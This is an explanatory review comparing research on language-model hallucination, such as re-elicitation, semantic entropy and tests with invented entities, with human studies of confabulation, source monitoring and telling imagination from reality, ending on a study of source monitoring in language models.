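A language model asked what year the Tay Bridge collapsed has no image or recording to misread. If it gives the wrong year, it may have stored nothing about the date, or it may have stored the right year but output a different one. Giving the model an encyclopedia article about the bridge would correct either error. Rewording the question or letting the model reason for longer can reliably help only if the right year is stored.

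Some researchers use probes to look for the stored fact, as they do with images. Most use only the answers, and they vary how they ask to see whether the right answer ever appears.

### One question, ten wordings

Kim and colleagues call this re-elicitation. They ask a question once, then ask it again with paraphrases that add no hints, with different instructions, and with different settings for how much chance enters into the choice of each word. If the original answer is wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

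- semantic illusion, if at least one response is correct
- expressed uncertainty, if no response is correct but at least one admits doubt
- confabulation, if every response is wrong and none admits doubt

The Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed in 1879. Suppose a model answers "1878" to "When did the Tay Bridge collapse?" and then responds to ten paraphrases of the question as follows (the responses are invented).

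| Paraphrase | Response |
|---|---|
| In what year did the Tay Bridge fall down? | 1878 |
| What year was the collapse of the Tay Bridge? | 1878 |
| The Tay Bridge collapsed in which year? | 1877 |
| Name the year of the Tay Bridge disaster. | 1879 |
| Which year saw the Tay Bridge collapse? | 1878 |
| The collapse of the Tay Bridge happened in what year? | 1878 |
| Give the year in which the Tay Bridge gave way. | 1881 |
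| What was the year of the Tay Bridge's collapse? | 1878 |
| In which year did the bridge over the Tay collapse? | 1878 |
| Do you know what year the Tay Bridge collapsed? | I'm not sure |

The label is "semantic illusion" because one paraphrase produced the right year. Removing that paraphrase would change the label to "expressed uncertainty", and removing the last one as well would change it to "confabulation". Kim and colleagues accept that the label depends on the paraphrases. Adding more can move a question out of the confabulation category but never into it, so they treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how much knowledge is inaccessible. They recommend about ten paraphrases, because labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on thirty.

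A bigger weakness is that a model can guess the right answer by luck. If it has retained only the decade and picks a year at random each time, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts and a 96% chance in thirty. The error would then be labelled a "semantic illusion" even though the model hasn't stored the year. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases carried almost no extra information about the answers, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. On the median question with this label, only 17% of Gemma's responses to thirty paraphrases were right, and 13% of Llama's, or about five and four right answers. That many is good evidence of stored knowledge if the answer is an obscure surname, but much weaker evidence if it is a year or a country.

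### What the labels predict

Kim and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia questions from TriviaQA and short factual questions from SimpleQA. At first, all the instructions told the models to give an answer and nothing else. They then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table shows the share of wrongly answered questions with each label.

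| Label | Answer-only instructions | "I don't know" also permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

In most cases, then, some variation brought out the right answer. The fall in persistent confident errors from 36% to 4% is partly a product of the labeling rule, because the new instruction supplemented the old ones instead of replacing them, and a single "I don't know" anywhere changes the label. The models still gave confident wrong answers to those questions whenever the instruction required an answer. But the result does suggest that few of these errors are firmly fixed, which fits the argument that training rewards guessing.

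Kim and colleagues also re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them the original question without the paraphrases or labels. The seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations they detected. Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%.

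Some of that gap follows from the definitions. An error counts as a semantic illusion if at least one variation has already fixed it, and as a confabulation if every variation has failed, so a new attempt has a fair chance of fixing a semantic illusion. Plain rewording would have been a useful baseline. Kim and colleagues reply that the gap also appears with methods that don't reword anything, including some that act on the model's internal activity. That makes the labels more useful for choosing a remedy, even if they don't prove what the model has stored.

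The seven uncertainty-based methods were also best at detecting errors where the model had already admitted doubt, which is where readers least need a detector. Their hallucination scores were highest, averaging 0.61, for questions labelled "expressed uncertainty", compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions.

Few researchers make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. About 15%, including some of the same papers, concluded that models need outside knowledge, and most of these had never checked whether rewording the question was enough. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The audit's categories are debatable.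 It lists the benchmark HalluLens among papers that count any factual error as a hallucination, although HalluLens argues at length against doing that.

### Semantic entropy

Re-elicitation requires an answer key, so it can classify errors in a test but can't detect them in answers to new questions. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that works without a key by measuring how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning.

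They sample ten answers with some randomness. A language model then compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. In the simplest version, semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The standard version weights the answers by the probabilities that the model assigns to them.

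One of their examples is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. A model sometimes gives the right answer, a mutation called KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D. Suppose that six of ten answers mean G12C and four mean G12D. Then

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all meant different things. Grouping by meaning matters because ten different wordings of "G12C" would also score 2.30 if each counted as a separate answer. A chatbot could decline to answer whenever the entropy is above some threshold.

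Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now old. The method's average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the wording. The method also works on longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

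The method can group answers incorrectly. When LLaMA 2 gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. More importantly, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't suited to consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data.

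Later work has reduced the computation the method needs and made its grouping less rigid. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to estimate the entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer, instead of sampling ten. Nikitin and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replaced strict groups with degrees of similarity, so that a year and a full date count as close. Both refinements still measure how much answers vary, so neither solves the problem of wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

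### Two incompatible definitions of confabulation

Farquhar and colleagues call the wrong answers about sotorasib confabulations, whereas Kim and colleagues would call them semantic illusions.

| Responses to one question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time | Confabulation | Confabulation |
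| The same wrong answer every time | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

The definitions agree only on the middle row. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would fit both definitions if no rewording of the question produced the right date or an admission of doubt. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement isn't between rival schools.

Kim and colleagues appeal to the clinical use of "confabulation", in which a patient fills a gap in memory. But under the clinical definition, the patient need not be wrong in every retelling or change the story each time, so it can't settle the matter. "Confabulation rates" from papers that use different definitions are not comparable, and a detector that works well for one kind may be useless for the other. Semantic entropy, for example, can't detect the errors in the last row, which Kim and colleagues regard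 as the most stubborn.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Another approach is to first establish which questions a model can answer, then look for conditions in which it fails. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, did this with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They showed each model three sample questions with answers, then collected six answers to a new question. If all six were wrong, they attributed the error to ignorance. If all six were right, they treated the model as having the knowledge. They set aside the few questions with a mix of right and wrong answers.

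They then repeated the known questions after various changes to the prompt. The models answered 4–24% of them wrong. They did worst when the prompt began with three false answers to other questions, but they still got 4–12% wrong after a simple instruction to be accurate. Llama, for instance, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful. The instruction may not have caused these errors, because these prompts also contained one sample question instead of three.

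Adding an instruction to answer factually, regardless of any problems in the text, corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, but at most about 3% of the errors they made from ignorance. As with Kim and colleagues' labels, some difference was inevitable, because the models had already answered every question in the first group correctly six times.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) therefore tried a remedy that doesn't depend on wording. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between right and wrong answers, and added it to the model's activity as it answered. This supplies no facts, so in principle it can help only if the model has the relevant knowledge. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors the model made despite having the knowledge, and 5–7% of those attributed to ignorance. The gap supports the classification,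 but the 5–7% may include answers the model had failed to retrieve, or lucky guesses produced by the change in activity.

They also found that one model's errors are a poor guide to another's. Among questions that two models could both answer, their errors overlapped by only 9–16%. A standard list of "hallucination questions" would therefore contain a different mix of missing knowledge and failed retrieval for each model tested.

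People also make errors despite having the relevant knowledge, and the best-known example is the Moses illusion. In *From Words to Meaning*, Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and about 80% answered "two", even though the ark was Noah's. The wrong name has to be similar enough to the right one to go unnoticed, and hardly anyone accepts "Nixon". Bredart and Modolo (1988), in *Moses Strikes Again*, found that people noticed the error more often when the sentence emphasised the name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark."

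Kim and colleagues took the term "semantic illusion" from this research, but it applies only loosely. The Moses question contains a false detail, unlike the Tay Bridge question. If it named Noah instead, "two" would be the right answer. People retrieve the story correctly but fail to check one word of what they have just read. This is closer to a perceptual error, in the sense of getting the input wrong, than to a failure to retrieve a date.

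### Knowledge that resampling does not bring out

A model may still store a fact that it never produces, even over many attempts. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list and trained a probe to score every candidate from the model's internal activity. For 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it.

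By the six-answer test, the model would be ignorant of those facts. Some of the 9% may be luck, because the correct answer is more likely to rank first by chance when the model has produced few different wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues also asked each question in only one wording, so rewording a question might have produced a correct answer when resampling did not. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model lacks information because it never answers correctly.

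Models appear to know much more if the right answer only has to be among their top five. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions from the database DBpedia, but had it among its top five for 57.9%. In one example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while also giving Olympia a high probability. This is weak evidence that the model knows the capital, because a model that had learned only which cities are in Washington could produce the same ranking.

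The best evidence on larger models comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, in which Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue the passage or answer a question about it. To check whether the model could retrieve the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the passage (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

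By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to retrieve roughly a quarter to a third without step-by-step reasoning, and 11–12% with it. In models designed for reasoning, it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to retrieve directly, but at most 20% of the facts that didn't seem to be stored. These questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues infer that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored.

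Facts from obscure pages were harder to retrieve than popular ones, even when the model had stored them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could directly retrieve only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Nearly all the models also did worse on reverse questions unless they were given a choice of answers, so they could evidently recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

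Part of the gap between storage and retrieval comes from the scoring. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as retrievable only if it succeeds on all four questions. Random variation therefore raises the count of stored facts and lowers the count of retrievable ones. A passage of about a hundred words may also help a model infer an answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that could be guessed. These problems less easily explain the strong effect of reasoning on stored facts.

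Model size probably explains much of the disagreement about whether missing knowledge or failed retrieval is more common. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor retrievable fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Missing knowledge is a common cause of error in small models, so results from models with 7 to 12 billion parameters don't reliably show how often the largest models lack a fact.

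Calderon and colleagues also found that phrasing made no significant difference in 104 comparisons of the overall distribution of scores. This need not contradict the idea of re-elicitation, because individual answers can change while the distribution stays the same. For example, one wording might bring out the date of the Tay Bridge collapse and another the date of a different disaster.

### Signals for familiar names

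A model can produce a false answer because it has stored a name but not the fact in question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found signals inside small Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. The study used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many signals, each active for only some inputs. One signal responded to names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another to the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up film *20 Angry Men*.

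The researchers then changed the strength of these signals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unfamiliar" signal made the model decline nearly every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing it made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "familiar" signal could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, though on average it reduced refusals only slightly. The researchers used random signals of the same strength as a control. The added signals were about twice as strong as the model's total activity at that point, so the experiment shows what effects they can have when imposed this strongly. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

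*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and signals for known subjects suppress this refusal. It can answer wrongly when it recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write.

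This would explain why a model may decline a question about an unknown person but give false details about a celebrity. The model could lack the knowledge in both cases, but only the false details are a gap-filling error. It also means that a familiarity signal is a poor test of whether the model has stored a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, so the model could still get other facts about that name wrong.

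### Questions about things that do not exist

Testers can rule out failed retrieval by asking about something invented, because there is no fact to retrieve. Any specific answer is then a gap-filling error. A blank image works the same way in tests of vision, since there is nothing in it to see.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that asks models about invented names. In one example, a model is asked about Storyhouse, an invented Hong Kong bookstore, and praises its "unique collections of novels" when it should reply that it has no information. The software generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't train a model on the answers. But it is hard to be sure that an invented name doesn't belong to something real. An arts centre and library in Chester, England, is called Storyhouse, and a model could be confusing the bookstore with it.

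A model that refused every question would get a perfect score on this test, so Bang and colleagues also ask precise questions based on Wikipedia. They assume Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models, so a good model should answer these questions without refusing.

Bang and colleagues also define hallucination relative to the training data. Suppose a model trained on data up to September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris Games, where the latest Summer Olympics were held. If it answers Tokyo, it is wrong, but the answer agrees with what it learned, so they call it a factual error and not a hallucination. The distinction is useful for developers, who would update the model to fix a factual error but teach it to abstain to fix a hallucination. Others will find it hard to apply because few companies publish their training data.

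Psychologists give people much the same test. In the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, which Paulhus and colleagues introduced in 2003, people rate how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, 30 of which are invented. The science section mixes "photon" and "nebula" with "cholarine" and "ultra-lipid". Because most items are real, researchers can use signal detection to separate what people know from how readily they claim to know it.

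Suppose Dev claims to recognise 90 of the 120 real items and 15 of the 30 invented ones. His hit rate is 0.75 and his false-alarm rate is 0.50, which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.34. Ella claims to recognise 60 real items and 3 invented ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of +0.64. Ella is better at telling real items from invented ones, although Dev claims to recognise more of the real ones.

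The psychologist David Dunning wrote in 2014 that about 90% of the people in his group's studies claimed some knowledge of at least one of nine invented concepts. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who considered themselves experts in a subject claimed more knowledge of invented terms in it, even after a warning that some of the terms didn't exist. Language models that give false details about familiar names resemble these people, but only in their behaviour.

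A person who ticks "cholarine" hasn't yet made a gap-filling error, because they haven't supplied any content. They may be boasting, or confusing it with choline or chlorine. Asking them to explain the term would help distinguish these cases. A model that describes Storyhouse's shelves has already given this kind of explanation.

### Tracing errors to the training text

When the training text is public, researchers can search it for the source of an error. For *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) collected 10,923 prompts in nine areas, including programming, summarisation and scientific references. They evaluated about 150,000 responses from 14 language models, using software that splits each response into small claims and checks them against a suitable reference. Even for the best models, up to 86% of claims were false in some areas.

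HALoGEN sorts a model's errors by what its training text contains. In type A, the text contained the correct information, but the model still got it wrong. In type B, the text contained the false claim, or the model took a true claim out of context. Type C covers fabrications with no apparent source in the text. If a model names the wrong university for a politician whose biography is in the training text, the error is type A. If it recommends a nonexistent software package whose name appears in the text, the error is type B.

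Bang and colleagues would exclude most type B errors from hallucination, since the output agrees with the training data. Some of these errors may reflect stable misconceptions. Type A errors are the obvious candidates for failed retrieval, but the model may not have stored the right information even if it was in the training text, for example if it appeared only once among trillions of words. A search can also miss a claim that is worded differently in the training text, which would make a type B error look like type C. The method is therefore most useful alongside a test of the model itself, such as Calderon and colleagues' cut-off passages.

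### Patients who do not say "I don't know"

Clinicians can ask a patient questions that almost nobody could answer, although they can't search everything the patient has read or experienced. The confabulation battery that the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba introduced in 1993 contains such questions. The later version has 165 questions in 11 sets of 15. Most sets test things a healthy person would know, such as their own history, the current date, famous events and their plans for the next day. In two sets, one on general knowledge and one on the patient's own past, the normal answer is "I don't know". The second includes questions such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985.

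The ordinary questions show where a patient's memory fails and whether the patient then admits not remembering or makes up an answer. Someone with amnesia may say they can't remember this morning's breakfast, while someone who confabulates may describe a meal they never had. The 30 unanswerable questions show whether the patient also makes up answers to questions that healthy people can't answer either. If confabulation were simply a habit of answering whenever memory offers nothing, patients who confabulate should invent answers to these questions too.

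Patients who confabulate usually say they don't know when asked unanswerable questions about their own past, as healthy people do. Dalla Barba and Decaix's *"Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?"* (2009) describes a rare exception, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome known as LM. He consistently gave detailed answers to such questions, including what he was wearing on the first day of summer in 1979. A language model that describes an invented bookstore is therefore behaving more like LM than like a typical patient who confabulates.

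Healthy people also produce false memories when the true ones are weak. Kopelman (1987), in *Two types of confabulation*, found that healthy people who retold a short story after a long delay made errors like those of patients with amnesia. He distinguished these errors, which a memory test provokes, from the false accounts that a few patients volunteer. An examiner who presses for an answer may therefore cause some of the confabulations counted in the battery, much as an answer-only instruction leads a language model to make more confident errors.

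Many patients' false accounts also contain real memories. A man who has been in hospital for a month may say he went to the office yesterday, because he went there every day for years. He still has the memory of going to the office but has attached it to the wrong day.

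## Testing whether the source of a memory or statement is known

A person who pictures locking the front door may later remember having locked it. A chatbot may guess early in a conversation that a repair will cost £4,000, and later refer to "the £4,000 you were quoted". Both are source errors, in which the content may be accurate but is attributed to the wrong source. Checking only the content can miss these errors, since the door may be locked and the repair may cost £4,000. A tester has to know where each item came from, which is easiest when the tester controls the source.

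### How people judge where a memory came from

Reality monitoring is judging whether remembered content was perceived or generated by oneself. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the standard account in 1981. In their view, memories have no label giving their source, so people infer it from cues. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* lists these cues as the amount of sensory detail, the context, and traces of the mental work that produced the memory. A real conversation usually leaves more sensory detail, and an imagined one leaves more traces of mental work. The inference can go wrong when the cues are unusual. For example, a word that came to mind without effort leaves little trace of mental work, so the person may later think they read it.

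The usual test uses pairs of words. On some trials, participants read a complete pair, such as "bread – butter". On others, they see "bread – ?" and think of a second word themselves. Later, the experimenter shows them the second words and asks whether they read each one or thought of it themselves.

Many versions also include new words, to distinguish forgetting a word from mistaking its source. In *Is it inside my head?*, a study of schizophrenia, patients recognised fewer of the words they had imagined than healthy people did, but were no more likely to report having heard those words.

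The total number of source errors also does not show whether a person favours one source when unsure. For example, two people may each make ten errors. One attributes five of their own words to the page and claims five of the page's words as their own. The other makes eight errors of the first kind and two of the second, because they favour the outside source when unsure.

*Monitoring what is real* found that healthy people also make more externalizing errors, in which they attribute their own material to an outside source, than internalizing errors, in which they attribute outside material to themselves. This held regardless of how the experimenters presented the material or what the participants did with it. An externalizing error is therefore not in itself a sign of illness.

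### Source errors in people who hallucinate

*Understanding Source Monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis* (Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues, 2022) pooled 44 studies with 1,566 patients and 1,175 healthy people. Twelve of the studies also compared patients who hallucinate with those who do not. The table gives the differences in error rates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Positive values mean more errors in the first group.

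| Error | Patients and healthy people | Patients with and without hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Own material attributed to an outside source | 0.41 (0.31 to 0.51) | 0.41 (0.17 to 0.65) |
| Outside material attributed to oneself | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.48) | 0.17 (−0.05 to 0.39) |
| Confusing what one imagined with what one did or said | 0.51 (0.32 to 0.71) | 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.62) |
| Confusing two outside sources | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.57) | 0.08 (−0.19 to 0.35) |

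Patients with psychosis made more source errors of every kind than healthy people. The right-hand column is more relevant to hallucination because it compares two groups of patients. Only externalizing errors clearly distinguish these groups, and correcting for unpublished studies lowers the difference only slightly, to 0.37.

Brookwell, Bentall and Varese (2013), in *Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies*, had reached a similar conclusion from 15 studies of patients and nine of the general population. They found robust effects in tests of source memory but not in self-monitoring tasks, in which people typically hear a voice, sometimes distorted, and say whether it is their own. Few self-monitoring studies were eligible, so that result may change.

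A difference of 0.41 is too small to be useful for diagnosis. If the scores follow bell curves, then in a random pair of one patient who hallucinates and one who doesn't, the patient who hallucinates would make more externalizing errors only about 61% of the time.

### The dispute over specificity

The right-hand column suggests, but doesn't establish, that hallucination goes with externalizing errors in particular. Ten studies measured externalizing errors in both groups of patients, but only three to seven measured each of the other errors. The intervals also overlap widely, so the difference in externalizing errors may not be larger than the difference in internalizing ones.

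Other results in the same review count against a close link between poor source monitoring and hallucination. Across 22 studies, the share of patients who hallucinated did not predict how much worse patients performed than healthy people. Only seven of 19 studies found that patients with worse source memory had more severe symptoms of any kind. Damiani and colleagues suggest that poor source monitoring may have more to do with a disturbed sense of self than with hallucination. They note that people with autism and Alzheimer's disease also have trouble with source monitoring, while people with major depression apparently do not.

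Research on other groups has produced similar findings. *The Reality Monitoring Deficit as a Common Neuropsychological Correlate* describes a deficit shared by schizophrenia and by mood disorders with psychotic symptoms. In *Misattributing the Source of Self-Generated Representations Related to Dissociative and Psychotic Symptoms*, participants who attributed their own items to the experimenter tended to score higher on dissociation, which includes memory gaps and becoming absorbed in one's thoughts. The correlation was weak, about 0.24.

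If externalizing errors contribute to hallucination, they should also be common in healthy people who are prone to it, but studies conflict on whether they are. Larøi, van der Linden and Marczewski (2004), in *The effects of emotional salience*, found that such people often attributed their own words to the experimenter, especially emotional words and words that had taken effort to produce. The finding about effort fits poorly with Johnson and Raye's account, in which effort should leave a trace that marks a word as one's own. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* later found no reduction in source monitoring among healthy people prone to hearing voices.

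Externalizing errors are probably somewhat more common in patients who hallucinate than in other patients, but many people who make them do not hallucinate. *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia* recounts a proposal by Richard Bentall and colleagues that patients with active hallucinations attribute internal events to an outside source when they are uncertain. This theory doesn't necessarily require a stronger association, because such a bias might matter only when the source of an inner event is hard to identify.

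These tests also differ from the symptom itself. A patient who wrongly remembers reading "butter" may not have seen the word at the time, whereas someone who hears a voice has to judge its source straight away. Dolcini points out that misattribution accounts do not easily explain why hallucinations can be so vivid. Experiments on imagery address this gap between test and symptom more directly, because participants judge what is real while they are still imagining.

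### Perky's hidden projector

In 1910, the psychologist Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to imagine objects, such as a banana, at a particular spot on a wall. Without telling them, she projected faint pictures of the same objects onto that spot. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) reports that none of the participants noticed that the pictures were real. One remarked, "if I hadn't known I was imagining, I would have thought it real".

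Here people mistook something real for imagination, which is the reverse of a hallucination. This suggests that intending to imagine something leads people to discount whatever matches it. Segal and Fusella later studied the effect using signal detection and, according to *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, found that imagining lowered sensitivity to real stimuli, particularly when the imagined and real stimuli involved the same sense.

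Attempts to repeat Perky's result have had mixed success. Quanta Magazine's *Is It Real or Imagined?* (2023) explains that some attempts tested each person many times, so participants could work out the purpose and adjust their answers. Someone who has noticed one real picture will also look out for the next.

### Imagery strong enough to pass for perception

More recent experiments suggest that imagery can add to perception. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, asked people to detect faint striped patches while imagining similar ones. People were more likely to report a real pattern when they were imagining the same one, and the experimenters ruled out expectation as the cause. The effect was on the criterion, the threshold for reporting a pattern, so it didn't show whether imagery had changed what people saw.

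To test this without alerting participants, Dijkstra and Fleming relied on only the last of each person's ten trials. People looked at flickering noise and imagined a striped patch tilted to the left or right, then rated how vivid it was. On the last trial, a faint real patch appeared in the noise, tilted either the same way as the imagined one or at right angles to it. Participants rated their imagery again and said whether the patch had been real or only imagined.

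Let X be the evidence from the screen, V the strength of the imagery and P the evidence a person uses to judge what is real. Leaving out a scaling factor, the experimenters compared three possibilities:

- P = X, if people keep imagery and perception apart
- P = X − V, if they discount what they are imagining, as in Perky's experiment
- P = X + V, if the two mix

In each case, the person answers "real" when P exceeds a threshold, which the experimenters set at 2.5 in their simulations. Suppose the screen contributes 1.0 and the imagery 2.0. If the two mix and the patches tilt the same way, the total is 3.0 and the person answers "real". If the patches tilt differently, their strengths don't combine, and neither exceeds the threshold.

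The results fitted mixing best. When the imagined patch matched the real one, 41% of people judged the real one to be real, compared with 25% when it didn't match. In the matching group, people who answered "real" rated their imagery as more vivid (3.1 out of 5) than those who didn't (2.2). In a second experiment, the screen showed only noise, but 40 of the 339 people in the final sample reported a real patch. They also rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did.

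The gap between 41% and 25% is probably too large, because the analysis left out 36 people who reported a patch with the wrong tilt. When the real and imagined patches didn't match, the wrong tilt was the imagined one. The analysis therefore excluded people who mistook their imagery for a real patch if they were in the mismatched group, but kept them if they were in the matched group. The second experiment excluded another 23 people for reporting the wrong tilt, presumably the one they hadn't imagined. Imagery can't explain those reports, so some of the remaining 40 people may also have been guessing.

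A fixed threshold also doesn't easily explain why, in the matching group, people with more vivid imagery on the earlier trials were more likely to dismiss the real patch as imaginary. If vividness simply added to the evidence, they should have been less likely to. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a threshold that separates imagery from perception. They also think the threshold depends on the setting, which might explain Perky's result, since people in 1910 had little reason to suspect a hidden projector.

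In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) tested whether people can tell when they have confused imagined signals with real ones, and found that their confidence did not separate the two.

### The brain signal for reality

Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, looked for the combined signal in the brain. People in a scanner imagined one of two striped patterns while watching visual noise. A real pattern appeared in the noise half the time, and they reported whether one was there. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, reflected the combined strength of imagery and perception and predicted on which trials people would confuse the two.

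Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* calls this activity a "reality signal". The researchers think that another region, the anterior insula, compares the signal with a threshold to produce a yes-or-no judgement. A hallucination could then occur because the signal is too strong or the threshold is too low. A person's answers alone can't show which is the cause, but a brain scan might, if the two regions do have these separate roles.

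So far the evidence is correlational. Dijkstra plans to test whether stimulating the fusiform gyrus changes what people take to be real. Schalk and colleagues electrically stimulated this part of the brain and changed what a patient saw, but that does not show whether a person would believe it was real.

Strength is unlikely to be the only cue. *Imagery* notes that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without believing in them, and that they can often move an image around at will, which they can't do with real things. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, agree that neither richness of detail nor a sense of control always separates imagination from perception. Some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also exert control when they direct their attention to real things. The paper proposes that the brain weighs several cues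 flexibly, which is close to what Johnson and Raye proposed for memory. This account is more plausible than a single threshold but harder to test, because almost any result could fit some weighting of the cues.

### The word-pair task in language models

A language model has no childhood or home to remember, but a conversation contains text from two sources, the user and the model. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether models can tell the two apart, using word pairs from an earlier study of people. The test covered six open-weight models, none of them a current leading model: two versions each of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B, plus Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

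On half the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. On the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It then rated how related the two words were, labelled the second word "external" or "internal", and rated its confidence.

Having the model repeat the supplied word distinguishes a reading error from a source error. The table shows the possible outcomes when the supplied pair is "bread – butter".

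| Word the model writes | Source it gives | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| butter | External | None |
| butter | Internal | Source error |
| toast | Internal | Reading error only, because "toast" is the model's own word |
| toast | External | Reading error, followed by a source error about "toast" |

Scoring only the source answers would give the wrong result for the last two rows. "Internal" would count as a source error and "external" as correct, because the experimenter had supplied a word on that trial.

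In the first experiment, the source question came either in the same reply or two turns later. All the models identified their own words perfectly. Accuracy on supplied words varied, and was as low as 47.9% for Gemma 3 12B in one condition. Misreading the supplied word was the strongest predictor of a wrong source answer, and was associated with odds of a correct answer more than 40 times lower. With misreadings excluded, estimated accuracy was between 90.9% and 99.7% for the five models with reliable estimates.

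The lowest figure, 90.9% for Gemma 3 12B, is misleading because it comes from a statistical model that assumes splitting the task over several turns affects every language model equally. In the raw data, Gemma labelled all 53 correctly repeated words "external" when it did the task in a single reply, but only 53.5% of 129 such words when the task took several turns. The combined figure is about 67%. Gemma had just copied those words correctly, so its mistakes in the multi-turn version are source errors.

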